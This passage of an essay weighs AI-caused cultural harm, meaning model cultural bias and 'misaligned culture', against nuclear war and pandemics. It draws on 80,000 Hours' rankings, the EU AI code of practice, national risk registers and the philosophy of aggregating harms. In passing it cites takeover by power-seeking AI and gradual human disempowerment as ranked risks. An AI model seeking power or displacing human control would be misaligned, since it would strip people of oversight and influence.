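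The break-even formula for cultural harm has no factor for contingency, the share of the harm that would not have happened without AI, so it also counts harm that would have happened anyway. With a contingency of 0.6, the permanent change that equalled an extinction risk of 0.8 percentage points would equal only 0.48 points. This matters because many of the cultural changes that people blame on AI, such as smaller families and more individual choice in marriage, began long before chatbots. If AI made a norm arrive ten years early and the norm then lasted 500 years, its contingency would be just 0.02.

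The definitions work best when an event mainly changes how long something lasts. They fail for an AI system that makes an old custom harsher without prolonging it, because the change in duration is zero. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues suggest defining contingency as the share of the total value that depends on the event.

They do not intend the framework to replace neglectedness and tractability, but they point out that neglectedness is a good reason to work on a problem only if each new worker achieves less than the last. *Against neglectedness*, a post on the EA Forum, also argues that 80,000 Hours gives this criterion too much weight.

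The criticism seems especially strong for culture, where returns to effort may increase at first. The pledges against footbinding, for example, achieved little until enough families had joined. A very small effort to change a norm can fail completely even when a larger one would succeed.

### Official lists of risks

The EU's AI Act obliges the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply. According to the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a systemic risk has three essential characteristics:

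1. It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. Its impact can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on a model.

Six other characteristics count towards the judgement: the risk grows with a model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is difficult or impossible to reverse, and lets a few actors or events do disproportionate damage.

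Every company that signs the code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, including those to "society as a whole". The code's examples include public mental health, non-discrimination and democratic processes, but not culture.

Some cultural harms could still fall under the code. It lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, and its definition of manipulation covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs across large populations. But cultural bias would probably fail the first essential test, because older and weaker models have it too. Misaligned culture fits some of the other characteristics well, especially reach and irreversibility, but it is often unplanned. It may also come from many companies' models together, and because each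 company assesses only its own, every developer could pass while the combined harm grew.

National risk registers leave out slow cultural change because officials use them to prepare for emergencies. For Britain's 2023 National Risk Register, officials scored each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The lowest likelihood score meant a chance below 0.2% and the highest a chance above 25%, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. To judge impact, they imagined a reasonable worst case and considered deaths, economic damage, and effects on essential services, public behaviour, the environment, security and international order.

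A pandemic received the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5% to 25%, with up to 840,000 deaths in the worst case. But about 1,000 deaths were enough for an emergency to get the highest score. That threshold suits planners who want to know when hospitals and police will be overwhelmed, but it means the scale can't be used to compare a bad flood with a nuclear winter.

The British register did not list cultural change as a risk, and it treated AI as a chronic risk that needed a separate kind of assessment. Switzerland's national risk analysis does count damage to cultural property and loss of confidence in the state. Cultural property here means things such as museum collections and historic buildings, so the analysis would count flood damage to an archive but not the decline of a language.

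The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to cultural harm because its risks include social conditions. It rests on a survey of people in business, government, universities and other organisations. Asked what was most likely to set off a global crisis in 2026, 18% chose economic confrontation between states, and 14% chose armed conflict, according to the World Economic Forum. Respondents also rated how severe each risk would be over longer periods. The World Economic Forum ranks the answers as follows:

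| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Societal polarisation | 3 | 9 |
| Armed conflict between states | 5 | Outside the top ten |
| Harmful outcomes of AI | Outside the top ten | 5 |
| Infectious diseases | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten |

Misinformation and polarisation are the items closest to misaligned culture, and over two years both rank above war. This ranking is good evidence that influential people worry about the state of public debate, but weak evidence of how much harm misinformation and polarisation do. The armed conflict category includes wars far smaller than a nuclear war, and infectious diseases are missing from both lists only a few years after COVID-19. Respondents also rated only severity, so their answers don't show where extra effort would achieve the most.

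### How 80,000 Hours ranks the problems

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours put takeover by power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics at the top of its list of core problems, followed by great power conflict. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd describes the top three as "nearly tied" in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. Nuclear war is no longer listed separately. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that 80,000 Hours now includes nuclear weapons under great power conflict because they are a major component of the most worrying wars.

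Engineered pandemics rank above war mainly because their worst case is deadlier and they are more neglected. Todd thinks a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people is about as likely in the next century as a large nuclear war, but that an engineered disease could kill over 90% of humanity. He also thinks the problem is unusually solvable. Laboratories could look for fast-growing genetic sequences in waste water, governments could stockpile better masks, and ultraviolet lamps could sterilise the air in buildings.

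AI takeover ranks high because people might never recover from it and few people work on preventing it. Gradual disempowerment, the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, could be just as permanent, yet 80,000 Hours lists it only as an emerging priority. 80,000 Hours labels its profile of the problem "exploratory" and is very uncertain about how likely the danger is and what would help. It also gives reasons for doubt: advanced AI might help people solve the problem, there may be no good solutions, and a future in which AI has most of the control might not be so bad. The lower ranking reflects how little anyone knows, not a finding that the danger is small. Todd thinks the right person could do more good by pioneering such a field than by joining an established one.

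The profile covers culture as one part of gradual disempowerment, with the example of media companies that use AI to make ever more addictive content. The list has no separate entry for cultural bias in models.

The ranking is a considered judgement rather than a calculation. In a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, 80,000 Hours said it had dropped numerical scores because they made the ranking look more precise than it was and had not really driven its views. The three criteria came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), 80,000 Hours' biggest donor, so agreement between the two organisations is not independent confirmation.

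The ranking also depends on values and on expectations about AI. According to 80,000 Hours, someone who gave no special weight to future generations, animals, extreme risks or the early arrival of human-level AI might put global health first. Someone who cared only about people alive today, but expected human-level AI by 2030, might still put AI and pandemics at the top.

### Money, staff and remedies

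Funding figures vary with what people count. 80,000 Hours puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year. Todd puts spending on preventing the worst pandemics at $1 billion from philanthropists and probably less than $10 billion in total. Using the larger figure instead of the smaller one makes the problem look up to ten times less neglected. Philanthropists gave only about $50 million a year to nuclear security in the late 2010s, according to the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, but governments spend far more on diplomacy, inspections and safe storage.

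Fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing risks from AI. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 of them study how to align and control AI systems, and that for many other AI risks the number is in the tens. Nobody seems to have counted the people who study misaligned culture. Forethought points out that a crowded field can contain a neglected problem. For example, many people resist autocracy, but very few study how to prevent military coups that use AI. Culture may likewise be a crowded field in which few people study misalignment.

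Cultural bias in models has the best-tested remedies, and the easiest is to change the prompt. Tao and colleagues told three versions of GPT-4 to answer survey questions as a person from a particular country. This brought the models' answers closer to those of people there for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. For the rest, the answers did not improve or got worse.

Better training data can improve a specific skill. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on pairs of good and bad responses to Persian offers. In situations that called for taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, its success rate rose from 37% to nearly 80%, almost as high as that of native speakers. But someone has to write such examples for every custom, and training a model to refuse a free taxi ride may not improve its advice about marriage.

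Companies can also ask the public what a model should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A model trained on the results showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and was just as capable. The experiment doesn't show how people from very different cultures would agree on the rules, because all the participants lived in one country.

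To address cultural misalignment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people and AI each have, requiring human oversight, and taxing AI-generated revenue. These are sensible first steps, but nobody has shown that any of them would keep a culture serving its people.

### The four harms side by side

The table applies the criteria to the two established dangers and the two kinds of cultural misalignment. The word "guess" marks a judgement that isn't based on a direct estimate.

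| Criterion | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Cultural bias of models | Misaligned culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | From 10 million deaths to more than 5 billion | 14.9 million deaths from COVID-19 in two years; over 200 million if a disease killed the same share as the 1918 flu | Hundreds of millions of users | Possibly everyone (guess) |
| Severity for each person | Death, injury or hunger | Death or illness | Usually slight, sometimes serious (guess) | From wasted time to loss of all influence (guess) |
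| Probability | 5% (experts) or 1% (superforecasters) by 2045 | As intense as 1918: once every few centuries; human-caused with over 100,000 deaths: 0.3% a year | Already happening | Mild forms exist; permanent form unknown |
| Duration | Years of famine; decades or longer to rebuild (guess) | Usually a few years | Months or years for each model; effect on norms unknown | Decades to permanent (guess) |
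| Reversibility | Deaths are final; society would probably recover (guess) | Deaths are final; societies have recovered | High, except where a language or custom dies out (guess) | Low if people lose the power to object (guess) |
| Neglectedness | About $50 million a year from philanthropists; much more from governments | About $1 billion from philanthropists; probably under $10 billion in all | Hundreds of researchers (guess), plus developers who want foreign customers | Tens of specialists (guess); huge indirect effort |
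| Tractability | Moderate; treaties have worked before (guess) | High; many known measures | High; prompts help with most countries | Unknown; no tested remedy |

Cultural bias has firm entries for the number of people affected and for tractability, but nobody has measured how much it harms those people. Almost every entry for misaligned culture is a guess or unknown. Misaligned culture could be worse than a pandemic or hardly matter, so adding up scores would give a precise but meaningless total.

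Suppose philanthropists spend $1 billion a year on pandemics and $10 million on cultural misalignment, though the second figure is a guess. Cultural misalignment would then be 100 times as neglected. Extra money would do as much good there as in pandemic prevention if the problem's scale multiplied by its tractability were a hundredth of the figure for pandemics. This would be true if, for example, the problem were a tenth as big and its remedies a tenth as effective. Anyone who thinks no remedy works should fund only research on it.

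### A comparison by present welfare

The simplest comparison leaves out future generations and counts only years of life. It starts with the lower bound for nuclear war, an expected loss of 500,000 deaths by 2045:

500,000 deaths × 40 lost years each = 20 million life-years

20 million life-years ÷ 8 billion people = 0.0025 years, or about one day each

All these inputs are illustrative, and the 40 years are a round figure for how much longer the victims would have lived.

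On these inputs, a cultural harm would equal the risk of nuclear war if everyone alive lost the equivalent of one day of life to it by 2045. Over 20 years, that is 0.0125% of a person's well-being, far too little for any survey to detect. Someone who spends an hour a week watching videos they would rather not have watched spends more than 40 days on them in 20 years, although an hour of mild regret is not nearly as bad as losing an hour of life.

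The threshold is much higher if wars can kill billions. The fuller illustration has 52 million expected deaths, a loss of 2.08 billion life-years, or about 95 days for each person. A cultural change would have to make everyone's life 1.3% worse for 20 years to match that loss. The proposed school trial of AI tutors could probably detect a change of that size.

### Whether many tiny losses can outweigh deaths

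Even with perfect data, some people would refuse to add up eight billion lost days and weigh the total against half a million deaths. Philosophers call this kind of adding "aggregation."

Governments could save lives by lowering every speed limit to 30 kilometres an hour, but almost nobody wants this, because millions of people would arrive later. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that anyone who accepts this trade-off accepts that enough small benefits can outweigh a death.

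Another argument concludes, by small steps, that a vast number of headaches would be worse than one death. It seems worse for a thousand people to lose both legs than for one person to die, and worse still for a million people to lose one leg. If each slightly milder harm to a much larger number of people is worse than the one before, the steps eventually lead to the headaches. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step was wrong, or deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

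T. M. Scanlon's best-known example supports the opposite view. Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most people think the station should rescue him however many millions are watching. Only Jones suffers something terrible, while each viewer misses at most 15 minutes of football and nobody experiences the viewers' combined disappointment.

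Some philosophers take a middle position. Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2014 that smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. On this view, many people each losing a leg might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. This fits most people's reactions to both cases, but its defenders still have to explain where in the sequence of small steps harms stop being relevant.

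The risk of nuclear war complicates Scanlon's argument because nobody knows who the victims will be, or whether there will be any. If 500,000 deaths are expected among eight billion people, each person has, on average, about a 1 in 16,000 chance of being killed. For each person, the choice is between that small risk and the certain loss of a day, which people could reasonably see as similar. Johann Frick has defended judging policies by each person's prospects in this way, and on his approach, rejecting aggregation gives no automatic priority to preventing the war. His critics reply that if the war comes, millions of particular people will die, each losing far more than a day.

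How a cultural harm is distributed could matter as much as its total. If AI companions ruined one day for everyone, the losses would probably not count on Voorhoeve's view. If they instead ruined two and a half years for only one person in a thousand, the total would still be about 20 million life-years, but 8 million people could each have a serious complaint. Studies of AI's effect on well-being should therefore report outcomes for the worst-affected users as well as the average.

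Adding up losses within one life is much less controversial than adding them up across people. A thousand slightly bad pieces of advice to the same woman could leave her in the wrong career or cut off from her family, and the objections to adding across people don't apply because she would experience the result herself.

### Tests for a cultural harm

To rank beside nuclear war and pandemics, a cultural harm would have to pass four tests:

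1. It leaves people worse off by a standard that the cultural change did not itself create.
2. AI causes a substantial part of it, so that much of the harm would not have happened anyway.
3. It is large enough, either for people now, over the long-term future, or by making another catastrophe more likely.
4. Extra work can reduce it.

A practice could pass the first test if many of its users would pay to have everyone give it up, as the students in the TikTok study would have. To apply the second test, researchers need to compare similar groups with and without AI.

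A harm can pass the test of size in several ways. A harm to people alive today would have to take between 1 and 95 days of life for each person in the world, depending on how deadly a nuclear war would be, and some of the loss should be serious for the people who bear it. A permanent harm would match the experts' 2022 estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons if it had about a 7% chance of destroying a tenth of the future's value. A temporary harm could also qualify if it raised the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, which the experts put at 5%, by a large fraction, such as a tenth. No study has yet shown that either kind of cultural misalignment reaches any of these sizes.

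Success on a small scale should be enough to pass the last test and justify more work. The test shouldn't require a perfect controlled trial, since nuclear diplomacy has never had one. For example, a company could give a random half of its users an AI companion that encouraged them to see their friends, then check a year later whether those users were less lonely than the rest.
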